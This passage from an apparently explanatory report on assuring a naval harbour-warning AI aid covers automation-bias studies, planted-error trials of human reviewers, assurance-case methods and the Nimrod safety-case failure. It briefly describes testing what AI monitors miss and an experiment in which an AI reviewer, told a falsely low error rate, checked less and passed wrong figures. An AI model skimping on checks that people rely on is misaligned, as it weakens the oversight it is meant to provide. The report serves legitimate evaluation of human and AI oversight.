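The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has set up programmes that measure other properties, though a tool could do well in all of them and still mislead a tired officer. In the Moment measures how closely an algorithm's choices match those of trusted people in problems with no agreed right answer, such as battlefield triage. SABER is meant to create a red team for battlefield AI, and AI Quantified is meant to produce mathematical guarantees of what a model can do.

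### Automation bias in national-security tasks

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

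People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. The pattern is plausible, but the percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, and guessing would give 2.5, so the average participant had little to lose by taking advice.

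In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

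Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested. Whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference. A commander who tells a watch that its new aid has passed every test may therefore make officers less likely to question the aid, even if the tests did not cover the conditions they face.

The comparison doesn't show that West Point's training caused the difference. Cadets chose a military career, took part voluntarily and did the experiment three years after the public. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public. The study couldn't measure errors of omission, where nobody acts because the tool gave no alert, and those errors matter a great deal for a warning aid.

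Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high, because the calculation appears to include cadets who were already right and kept an answer that the AI agreed with. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds and received AI advice 44 per cent of the time, which gives about 519 trials, and the calculation uses 516. Rejecting correct advice is still a real danger. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the crew overrode it.

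Studies outside the armed forces suggest that results depend on who takes part. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. The four that found none all used experts doing tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. When experts doing realistic tasks did show bias, it was much weaker. A navy should therefore test its own watch officers rather than assume that the error rate of the public or the cadets applies to them.

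### Approval in practice

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that staff using the Israeli army's Lavender system often spent about 20 seconds checking each person it marked before approval, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They reportedly did so even though a sample check had found that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong. The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

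Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds to give approval was probably incorrect. They attribute how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, the speed of approval would not have changed the main decision, which was how much error to tolerate.

In 2023 the army said its goal for Gospel, Lavender's companion system, was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Close agreement, like a high approval rate, could mean either that the machine is accurate or that people are not scrutinizing its recommendations. The two explanations can be distinguished only in cases where the machine is known to be wrong.

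Anna Mysyshyn warned Congress in September that an approval button doesn't demonstrate control. Military Times reports that she wanted tests under realistic time pressure to cover bias, reliability and the protection of civilians, and to establish whether operators can interrupt a system. At the same hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

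Few organisations have measured how well people review AI output. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in its field. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test in which ten expert reviewers judged fake threat reports to be genuine as often as real ones.

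A decision-support tool can influence a decision by selecting the evidence as well as the options. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, doubts that approval can work at all when a language-model agent chooses which sensors to trust. The person approving a strike is then like a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect because a police officer withheld the alibi. This is a serious objection to testing only the final recommendation, though it is strongest when the person has no other source of information. An officer with a lookout and a harbour list can sometimes notice what is missing, and a trial can measure how often that happens.

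### Designing a trial with planted errors

In a planted-error trial, the organisers insert recommendations they know to be wrong among correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones people approve. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that US rules impose sanctions on medical laboratories that don't test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples. It proposes the same method for AI companies, where testers have already planted failures to measure what AI monitors miss. No company has published such a test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors.

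*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, gives the number of errors that get through. If V is the number of recommendations, p the share that are wrong and d the share of errors that people catch, then:

errors approved = V × p × (1 − d)

Suppose the fictional aid makes 40 recommendations an hour, 5 per cent are wrong and the officer catches 60 per cent of those. The officer approves 40 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.8 wrong recommendations an hour, or nearly ten in a twelve-hour watch.

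The navy's own records would include only the errors that someone caught, which number V × p × d, or 1.2 an hour. If officers became careless and the catch rate fell to 30 per cent, recorded errors would halve to 0.6 an hour and the aid would seem to be improving, even though approved errors had risen to 1.4 an hour. Planted errors avoid this problem because the organisers know about every one.

The trial also has to reflect the time available. At 40 recommendations an hour, an officer who does nothing else has 90 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, the officer can check only 30 an hour, leaving ten unchecked however well the officer is trained.

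The port team could run the trial in a simulator with recorded traffic, so that no order reaches a real patrol boat. The officers should know that the aid makes mistakes, as they would in service, but not how many it will make or when. The planted errors should come from the hazard list: an old position, a false identity, a missing option, an interception outside the permitted area. Some should be as subtle as the weather mistake in DASH 2. To address Davidovic's objection, other errors should be in the picture itself, such as a small boat that the lookout can see but the aid's map never shows.

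For each planted error, the organisers should write down beforehand how an officer could notice it. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in rounds where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. If an officer approves an error that nothing available to the watch would have revealed, the fault is in the design, not the officer's conduct. The remedy is another source of information or a rule that sends such cases to headquarters.

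The frequency of errors in a trial matters because people are more likely to miss rare things. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10 per cent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1 per cent of them on average, and they missed a smaller share when the cells were more common. A trial in which half the recommendations are wrong would therefore probably overstate what share of errors officers catch in service.

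Keeping errors rare makes the trial longer. To estimate a catch rate near 60 per cent to within 10 percentage points, the team needs about 92 planted errors if each catch or miss is independent. Results from the same officer are correlated, because some officers are more careful than others. With ten errors per officer and a correlation of 0.1, the number rises to about 175, or 18 officers. At a 5 per cent error rate, each officer would have to review 200 recommendations, which takes five hours. The trial would therefore take 90 officer-hours, which is a lot for one port but little for a navy that plans to use the aid for ten years.

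The team should record at least the following:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Wrong recommendations that the officer refused, corrected or referred, as a share of all wrong ones |
| Wrongful rejections | Correct recommendations that the officer refused, as a share of all correct ones |
| Time | From the recommendation's appearance to the decision, including any checks |
| Workload | Missed radio calls and other neglected tasks, with the officer's own rating of effort |
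| Unaided performance | The same measures of error and time when officers work without the aid |

The catch rate is only informative alongside the rate of wrongful rejections, because an officer who refuses all advice catches every error. Suppose a new display raises the catch rate from 60 to 75 per cent but also raises wrongful rejections from 5 to 20 per cent. Approved errors fall from 0.8 to 0.5 an hour, while refusals of good advice rise from 1.9 to 7.6 an hour. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the officer wrongly refused. Extra hails do little harm, but a delayed interception could let an attacker through.

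Time also needs to be considered together with errors. Lijo recommends comparing the whole job with and without AI, then dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors that get through. If the aid saved 30 seconds per vessel but caused one more wrong approval per 100 vessels, it would save time overall only if each wrong approval took less than 50 minutes to put right. This method works for wasted patrols, but nobody should use it to weigh time saved against lives.

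Half the officers should start with the aid and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. Some sessions should run at three in the morning, with the harbour radio on. Henley reports that operators' trust in the tools rose steadily during DASH 3 and presents this as a success. A trial with planted errors would show whether operators had become worse at catching mistakes over the same period.

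### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell officers accurately how often the aid is wrong. Lijo tested a version of this on an AI reviewer that checked another model's financial briefs. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may not behave like that reviewer, but the cadets' response to descriptions of testing suggests a similar effect. The port team could tell half its officers the true error rate for the current conditions and tell the rest only that the aid has passed its tests.

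A more accurate tool may not reduce approved errors as much as expected. In Lijo's mathematical model, a person who balances the cost of checking against the cost of mistakes checks less as the tool improves. The share of errors that gets through stays the same until the tool is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate. If an update cut the tool's error rate from 5 to 1 per cent but the catch rate fell from 60 to 20 per cent, approved errors would drop from 0.8 to 0.32 an hour, a 2.5-fold reduction compared with the fivefold reduction in the tool's own errors. The team should repeat the trial with officers after a major update, even when the tool itself has clearly improved.

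Practice with frequent errors may counteract the tendency to miss rare ones. In a field experiment on a medical image platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20 per cent and varied only the practice items, on which workers received feedback. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half the practice items contained them. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. For the port, this suggests giving officers a short exercise before each watch, with half the recommendations in the exercise wrong. The organisers would have to check that this doesn't lead officers to reject correct recommendations.

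Whether a second reviewer helps depends on how the reviewers' decisions are combined. If two officers each catch 60 per cent of errors independently and either can block a recommendation, together they catch 84 per cent, and approved errors fall from 0.8 to 0.32 an hour. But wrongful rejections rise from 5 to almost 10 per cent. The real gain is also likely to be smaller, because officers who look at the same screen tend to miss the same things. Majority voting can make detection worse. When most of the students in the cell experiment missed the rare cells, a group of seven missed more of them than a typical individual.

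Explanations need testing too. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that oversimplified or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the most effective designs get people to check the output. The port could require the officer to record an assessment before seeing the aid's recommendation. This would keep the officer's opinion independent, but it takes time, and after a late detection the officer has only four minutes. The port may do best to limit this requirement to interceptions and referrals.

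*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes checkpoints where a person must intervene once a situation passes a set threshold, but reports no trial of them. If a checkpoint appears 40 times an hour, officers could easily start pressing the button without reading, so the team should count how many planted errors get through in the fifth hour as well as the first.

The team needs about 150 independent planted errors with a remedy and another 150 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60 to 75 per cent. It may need fewer if each officer works both with and without the remedy, because it can then compare officers with themselves. The team should choose one or two of these remedies for a full trial and try the others on a small scale first, because a team that tests ten ineffective remedies has a good chance of finding one that appears to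 work.

In some runs of the trial, the organisers should withdraw permission after the officer has approved an interception, then measure how long the order to stop takes to reach the patrol crew and how long the boat takes to turn away. In some of these runs, the link should already be down when permission is withdrawn. If the boat regularly reaches the vessel before the crew hear the order, the officer can't reliably stop an interception, however carefully they reviewed the recommendation.

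## Building the assurance case

The fictional port team now has results from trials, replays and a planted-error experiment, as well as a red team's report. An assurance case connects these results to the main claim so that someone who took no part in the work can follow the reasoning and find its weak points.

### The parts of an argument

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the enforcement point rejects an order whose authority has lapsed". Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as a test log. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, and it is the part people most often leave out. A log of 300 rejected orders supports the claim about lapsed authority only if the test orders took the same route as real ones. Context defines the claim's terms and the software version and area it covers. An assumption is something the case relies on without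 proof, such as the watch roster being accurate.

The two common notations for assurance cases are claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument in CAE as a rule that connects what people know to what they are claiming. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses GSN throughout. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", a piece of evidence is a "solution", and a "strategy" explains how a goal divides into smaller ones. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own symbols. GSN makes a missing assumption easier to notice, while CAE is quicker to learn. A small team can put the same content in an indented outline.

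The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a guide for British project teams, recommends drawing the diagram early and replacing assumptions with evidence as the work proceeds. It also warns that a poor diagram can look more rigorous than it is, because readers find it harder to spot a missing claim than to check the ones shown. Comparing the diagram with the hazard list helps find missing claims, but only for hazards that somebody has already thought of.

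### Safety cases in British defence

A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is about safety. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators set goals, and the operators, who knew their plants best, had to show how they met those goals. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) favours the approach but acknowledges that industries adopted it because it seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* describes a common failure in which the safety case becomes a store of documents with nothing linking them to the safety claim.

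In defence the main standard is Def Stan 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). It binds contractors when their contract includes it, and they can agree changes to it with the ministry. They must supply a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Several of its requirements suit AI well:

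- The evidence must be diverse, so that an error in one item doesn't bring down the whole argument.
- The engineering work must be capable of finding counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system might not meet its safety requirements.
- If the evidence falls short, the safety case report must explain why the system should operate anyway and how to reduce the remaining risk.
- If nobody can trace a requirement into a machine-learning model, the contractor must argue in some other way that the system meets it.

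Only an accountable person, not the contractor, can judge that the risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The standard covers risk to life and health. It would cover an attack that the fictional aid misses, since people in the port could die, but not an unauthorized interception that endangers nobody. The port team therefore needs an assurance case broader than a safety case. The team should still pass the AI's safety risks to whoever maintains the safety case for the whole watch room. In military aviation, the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) calls for the system safety case to include all risks from AI, along with the uncertainty in any figures for them.

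### The case for the warning aid

The outline below is fictional, and it groups the team's earlier sub-claims into six branches.

- Main claim: within its written scope, the aid helps watch officers find and respond to threats to the port, without unacceptable risk to anyone it affects.
  - Context: the scope statement, the hazard list and the software versions that the team tested.
  - Assumption: only one vessel at a time needs intercepting, because the port has one patrol boat.
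  - Argument: the following claims together answer all eight hazards.
    - A. Authority: nobody can carry out a recommendation beyond current authority, whether or not the link is working.
    - B. Evidence currency: the aid marks or withholds a recommendation when its data are too old or its sources conflict. Evidence: tests with delayed and contradictory inputs.
    - C. Traceability: a reviewer can reconstruct any recommendation and what the officer did with it. Evidence: monthly replays.
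    - D. Performance: the aid finds vessels early enough, lists every action the officer may order and warns when conditions leave its scope. Evidence: trials in each important combination of conditions.
    - E. Human judgement: officers with a realistic workload catch enough wrong recommendations. Evidence: the planted-error trial.
    - F. Security: an attacker can't make claims A to E false without the watch noticing in time. Evidence: the red team's report.

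Branch F is the hardest to support, because it covers every other branch and a red team can only report the attacks it tried.

To develop branch A, the team asks how an order could exceed current authority. Someone may have written the rules wrongly or entered a later change wrongly. The program may misapply the rules, the order may go around the program, or the authority may change after the check. Each possibility needs a sub-claim:

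| Sub-claim | Evidence (fictional) | Type of argument |
|---|---|---|
| A1. The rules match the duty commander's order | A legal officer compared each paragraph with its rule, and the program agreed with staff in 120 cases they had worked out by hand | Review |
| A2. The program permits an interception only if the request satisfies every field | Each of the nine fields is satisfied or not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations; the program permitted only the one with all nine satisfied | Deterministic |
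| A3. The patrol crew act only on orders that have passed the check | In drills, the crew refused all 40 voice orders that came without an authorization number | Probabilistic |
| A4. The authority is still current when the order goes out | Testers withdrew authority after the verdict in 300 runs, and the enforcement point rejected every order | Probabilistic |
| A5. Headquarters staff enter changes correctly | Training records and a written procedure | Qualitative |

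The Ministry of Defence's guide to notation ranks these types, from strongest to weakest, as deterministic, probabilistic, review and qualitative. The ranking is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't account for relevance. The 512 combinations establish how the program combines the fields, but they don't show that it measures 12 miles correctly, so the team also needs tests just inside and outside the limit. A5 is the weakest sub-claim because training records don't measure mistakes. The team could easily improve it by asking staff to enter 60 changes during a night exercise and counting the errors.

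A sixth possibility is that the program applies correct rules to a false position or identity. Branches B and F cover this, so branch A depends on them, and the outline should link A to both.

### Two defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case. The nearest term in Def Stan 00-056 is counter-evidence, but a defeater can also be an objection that nobody has yet tested.

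The first defeater concerns A3. The crew ask for an authorization number when an order comes by voice, but they can't check it, so an officer in a hurry could read out an old one. The 40 drills didn't cover this because none of their orders came with a number. The team gives the crew a handheld device that verifies numbers without a connection and accepts each number only once. In 60 unannounced drills with old or invented numbers, the device rejects every number and the crew turn back every time. By the formula used for the other trials, the true failure rate could still be about 5 per cent, which the team judges low enough for an emergency channel. The Ministry of Defence ranks engineering controls, such as the device, above administrative ones, such as an instruction to ask for a number. The team keeps the defeater in the case beside its answer so that anyone who later replaces the device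 knows what it was for.

The second defeater has no complete answer. If headquarters withdraws its authority while the link is down, the watch can't know, and claim A is false as written. The lease limits how long this lasts. Suppose again that outages last ten minutes on average and that headquarters withdraws authority at random, once every 600 minutes on average. With a six-minute lease, headquarters would withdraw authority while the watch still held the lease in about 0.75 per cent of outages. If the port has 100 outages a year and the officer orders an interception after the withdrawal in one in 20 of those outages, the watch would make an unauthorized interception about once in 27 years. The narrower permission to stop a boat that has come within three miles lasts an hour, so for those boats the figure rises from 0.75 to about 1.6 per cent.

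The team could make claim A true by rewording it to "beyond the authority last received". That wording is more accurate, but it would hide the problem from anyone who read only the claim. The team should therefore keep the defeater in the case, mark it as residual risk and send the estimate to the accountable person, noting that well-timed jamming would make the true figure higher.

### What the methods for AI add

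The best-known method for machine learning is AMLAS, from the University of York, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out in six stages:

1. Define what the whole system's safety requires of the machine-learning component.
2. Turn those requirements into measurable ones for the model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
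4. Train the model and justify the choices made.
5. Verify the model on data that it did not learn from.
6. Integrate it into the system and test it there.

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a ready-made argument pattern with its own evidence, returning to earlier stages when a test fails. This takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, lists 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process.

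The first two stages matter most for a decision support tool because that is when the team must account for human oversight and automation bias. Suppose the navy tolerates one wrong approval per 100 recommendations. If officers catch 60 per cent of errors, the aid may be wrong 2.5 per cent of the time. If they catch only 30 per cent, the limit falls to 1.4 per cent. The accuracy the model needs therefore depends on how many errors officers catch in the trial, and the team must repeat the calculation if a more accurate aid makes officers less watchful. A team using AMLAS starts from the safety requirements already set for the whole system, so the process won't show whether those requirements are wrong. Paterson and colleagues also limit AMLAS mainly to conventional machine learning. It would suit the aid's camera model, but not a language model that writes reasons for a recommendation.

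In April, Rajiv Murali, a product safety engineer at Thales UK, gave a talk on using AMLAS for machine learning with ships' cameras, *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026). The approach combines AMLAS with STPA and requires stricter assurance when people supervise the system than when they approve each action. The published abstract reports no results. The difference makes sense if people catch errors when they approve each action, but a team shouldn't accept weaker evidence for an advisory tool until it has measured how many errors people catch.

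The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, also from York, places AMLAS inside a larger structure. An ethical argument is at the top, and an argument for the safety of the whole system is below it. The lowest level has separate arguments for models with a specific purpose, where AMLAS applies, and for general-purpose models. The BIG argument's most useful addition for decision support is a claim about human autonomy. Habli and colleagues point out that people are a weaker safeguard if the system doesn't respect their ability to decide. A team can use this claim to argue about omitted options and persuasive wording.

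Another BIG claim fits armed forces badly because it requires eliminating cases in which some group bears risk without benefit. Civilians near an enemy position get no benefit from a tool that helps to attack it, so no targeting tool could meet this claim literally. A military team would have to argue from the law's limits on civilian harm instead.

Lee and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency, propose reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence. They argue that traditional safety cases assume a stable design with known ways of failing, whereas developers discover what a large model can do only after training it. A supplier may also make changes to the model that the buyer can't control, so the templates include a pattern for updates. Their case study, a government system for evaluating tenders, is closer to decision support than a self-driving car is. However, the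 crew of a vessel under attack can't challenge a decision the way a losing bidder usually can.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the safety cases that frontier AI developers and researchers have begun to write. One case cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument linking the evidence to the claim. Their broader criticism is that these cases concentrate on the decision to release a model and conclude that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that testing is only one step. They want safety cases to be based on a hazard and risk assessment and to include evidence from the whole life of the system.

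A navy that buys a language model can't change how the supplier trained it, so testing may be most of what it can do to assure the model itself. But the navy does design the enforcement point, the lease and the officer's workload, so the critique applies fully to them. A planted-error trial just before fielding doesn't justify giving officers 90 seconds for a check that takes two minutes. Habli co-authored AMLAS, BIG and this critique, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three separate groups would be.

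### The comparison with people

JSP 936 offers a simpler argument, based on its benchmark that AI should perform at least as well overall as whatever it replaces ("Globally At Least Equivalent", paragraph 77). Where AI replaces technology or human decision-making, a team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before (paragraph 208). The Ministry of Defence gives route planning as an example. There is a strong case for this argument, because people on watch make mistakes too, and refusing a tool that makes half as many would leave the port less safe.

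The argument depends on a measured baseline, and most organisations don't have one. Lee and colleagues note that the human or automated systems used for comparison were often never formally certified. Suppose the port's records show four mistaken interceptions out of 40 (10 per cent) before the aid arrived. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 3 to 24 per cent. If officers with the aid make ten mistakes in 200 (5 per cent), the true rate could be between 2 and 9 per cent. The ranges overlap, so the team can't yet claim an improvement.

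People and tools also have to be compared under equal conditions. Habli and colleagues describe a model that recommended doses of a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. It proposed a sudden large change of dose in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians with the same patients. After retraining, the model's figure fell to 8 per cent. This is much closer to the clinicians' behaviour, as they say, but it is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate and would fail an equivalence test on that measure. The shortfall was visible because the model and the clinicians were compared on the same cases. The US Air Force's DASH 3 sprint did not give people and tools equal conditions.

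For a decision support tool, the right baseline is the same officers working without the aid, which the planted-error trial also measures.

Speed is a more serious problem, because a lower error rate can still produce more errors. Suppose officers alone assess ten vessels an hour and get 5 per cent wrong, which is 0.5 errors an hour. With the aid they assess 40 an hour and get 2 per cent wrong, which is 0.8 errors an hour, or 60 per cent more. If a targeting staff uses AI to approve ten times as many strikes, its error rate has to fall by 90 per cent to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same. Assessing more vessels may still be worthwhile if it finds more attackers, so the team has to count missed threats as well. One of the BIG paper's examples, a satellite system that detects wildfires, has a better form of limit. Its false alarms must not exceed the existing service's average of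 52 a month, however many images it examines.

The word "globally" also allows an improvement for one group to hide greater harm to another. Suppose 900 cargo ships and 100 fishing boats pass the port, and officers misjudge 4 per cent of each, or 40 vessels. With the aid, they misjudge 2 per cent of the cargo ships and 15 per cent of the fishing boats, or 33 vessels. The total is lower, but the risk to fishing crews has nearly quadrupled. A fairer claim would be that, for each type of vessel, officers with the aid make no more harmful mistakes a month and miss no more threats than they would without it. If the team can't support that claim, it shouldn't use the comparison.

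### Expressing confidence

One way to help readers judge how far to trust a finished case is to write a short confidence argument for each important link. GSN marks these links with a black square called an assurance claim point. For example, Habli and colleagues attach one to the list of hazards, linking it to a separate argument about how the team produced and reviewed the list. These arguments are in words, so they can't be added into a total score, but they show a reviewer where to look.

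A second method is to count defeaters. The team might report that it found 30 and resolved 26, and describe the other four. The description matters more than the count, because a team that searches less thoroughly will find fewer defeaters and may appear more confident.

Other methods use numbers. Subjective logic divides each judgment into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which distinguishes mixed evidence from very little evidence. A Bayesian network assigns probabilities to claims and includes the causes they share.

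Multiplying the team's confidence in each branch ignores shared causes, because it assumes that the branches fail independently. If the team is 95 per cent sure of each of the six branches, the product is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. If the branches tend to fail together, the chance that all six hold could be as high as 95 per cent, and if each fails in different circumstances, it could be as low as 70 per cent. The product also depends on how the team draws the outline. If it divided the same case into 24 claims and gave each 95 per cent, the product would fall to 29 per cent with no change to the aid.

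Multiplying probabilities can also make a case look too strong, particularly where one claim is a backup for another. One fault could defeat both branch A and branch B, as when two sensors share a clock. The probability that both are false is then far higher than the product of their separate probabilities of being false. Diverse evidence therefore has to differ in its possible faults as well as its format.

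The inputs are often less reliable than they look. A trial that supports a failure rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence doesn't make the claim 95 per cent likely to be true, since the test boats may not have resembled real ones. The branches also have no numbers for hazards that nobody listed. JSP 936 calls risk in the assurance process itself "assurance risk", and in paragraph 206 the Ministry of Defence forbids using AI where problems in that process present too much risk.

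For the port, the team should probably give numbers only for claims with trial data, such as A3 and A4, and write confidence arguments for the rest. A network would be worth building for the clock and the radar, because several branches depend on them. The accountable person will learn more from a page listing the weakest links and open defeaters than from a single percentage for the whole case.

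## Reviewing the case and deciding whether to field the tool

Before accepting the remaining risk, the accountable person needs a review by people who did not build the case. The builders have usually stopped noticing what they left out, and a long, expensive case can still fail on the one hazard that matters. The best-known defence example of such a failure is the safety case for a British aircraft.

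### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. *The Nimrod Review*, a government-commissioned inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

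The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fatal hazard, H73, was in both groups, so it had been listed but not properly assessed. At handover meetings, the company gave the misleading impression that the work was complete.

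The people who knew the Nimrod best had no part in preparing its safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that very few staff at the aircraft's home base knew the case existed, and that officials signed it off during a slide presentation. The aircraft had a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s. A reviewer who read the open entries in the case and asked the base's engineers about leaks would have had a good chance of finding the danger.

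Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the armed forces write them in-house with a major role for operators and maintainers. That should produce better cases, but they still need checking, and Haddon-Cave found that audits tended to examine the process rather than the substance.

### The review, step by step

A review of the fictional port aid's case could go in this order:

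1. Check that the reviewers are independent and competent.
2. Restate the main claim in the reviewers' own words.
3. Attack the assumptions.
4. Trace a sample of the evidence back to the raw data.
5. Replay recommendations that the reviewers have chosen.
6. Search for missing hazards.
7. Record an approval, conditions or a refusal.

QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser, but the Nimrod case was still accepted, so the title is not enough. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading AI audits on three scales: who carries them out, which technology they run on and what evidence they use. An audit scores zero if the testers use the same family of model as the system they are testing and the operator can rewrite the logs. This is sensible because a language model may share the blind spots of other models in its family. At the port, the reviewers should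 not report to the project manager, and they should compare the logs with the fingerprints stored at headquarters.

Competent reviewers are harder to find. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on discussions with people involved in certifying AI for machinery, concludes that auditors need a high level of expertise in both safety assurance and data science. Few people have both, so the navy might appoint a team made up of a safety engineer, a data scientist, a legal officer and a watch officer from another port. It could test the team by planting five flaws in a practice copy of the case. If the team finds only two, its approval of the real case would be weak evidence that the case is sound.

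Even competent auditors may reach different verdicts on the same case. Two of the port's reviewers should therefore judge it separately before they discuss it, and the record should include any disagreement. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) would reduce disagreement by making each step of the argument deductive, so that if the evidence and assumptions are true, the conclusion must be. Deductive steps require more evidence, but a reviewer who rejects the conclusion then has to say which premise is false. The paper also requires explicit counterclaims.

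Restating the claim shows whether everyone understands it the same way. The reviewers might write, "In visibility above one mile, and with one patrol boat, this aid helps officers respond to one threat at a time." If the port commander expected protection in fog, the reviewers will discover the disagreement before the tool is fielded. Haddon-Cave recommends arguing that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", because no system is absolutely safe and the second wording encourages people to look only for supporting evidence.

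For each assumption, the reviewers ask what they would expect to see if it were false, then look for it. The port team assumed that only one vessel at a time needs intercepting. If the harbour's records show two suspicious vessels at once on six of the last 300 nights, or about seven nights a year, the assumption fails too often to treat as a minor caveat.

Checking the evidence means examining the records behind the summaries. In the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector complained of audits that "chase paper trails" without checking what happens on the ground. The port team reports that the patrol crew turned back in all 60 drills that used false authorization numbers. A reviewer could ask for the radio recordings and the boat's position log from several of these drills. If the boat never left the quay, the drills tested the handheld device but not whether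 a crew already approaching a vessel would turn back.

A small sample can miss errors in the evidence. Suppose the case cites 200 pieces of evidence and ten of them do not match their raw data. A random sample of 20 has a 34 per cent chance of missing all ten, while a sample of 60 has less than a 3 per cent chance. Reviewers should also check every item behind a hazard that could kill someone, whether or not it is in the random sample.

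The reviewers themselves should also pick the traces to replay, and should include nights when the aid recommended nothing. They will need the raw recordings for those nights.

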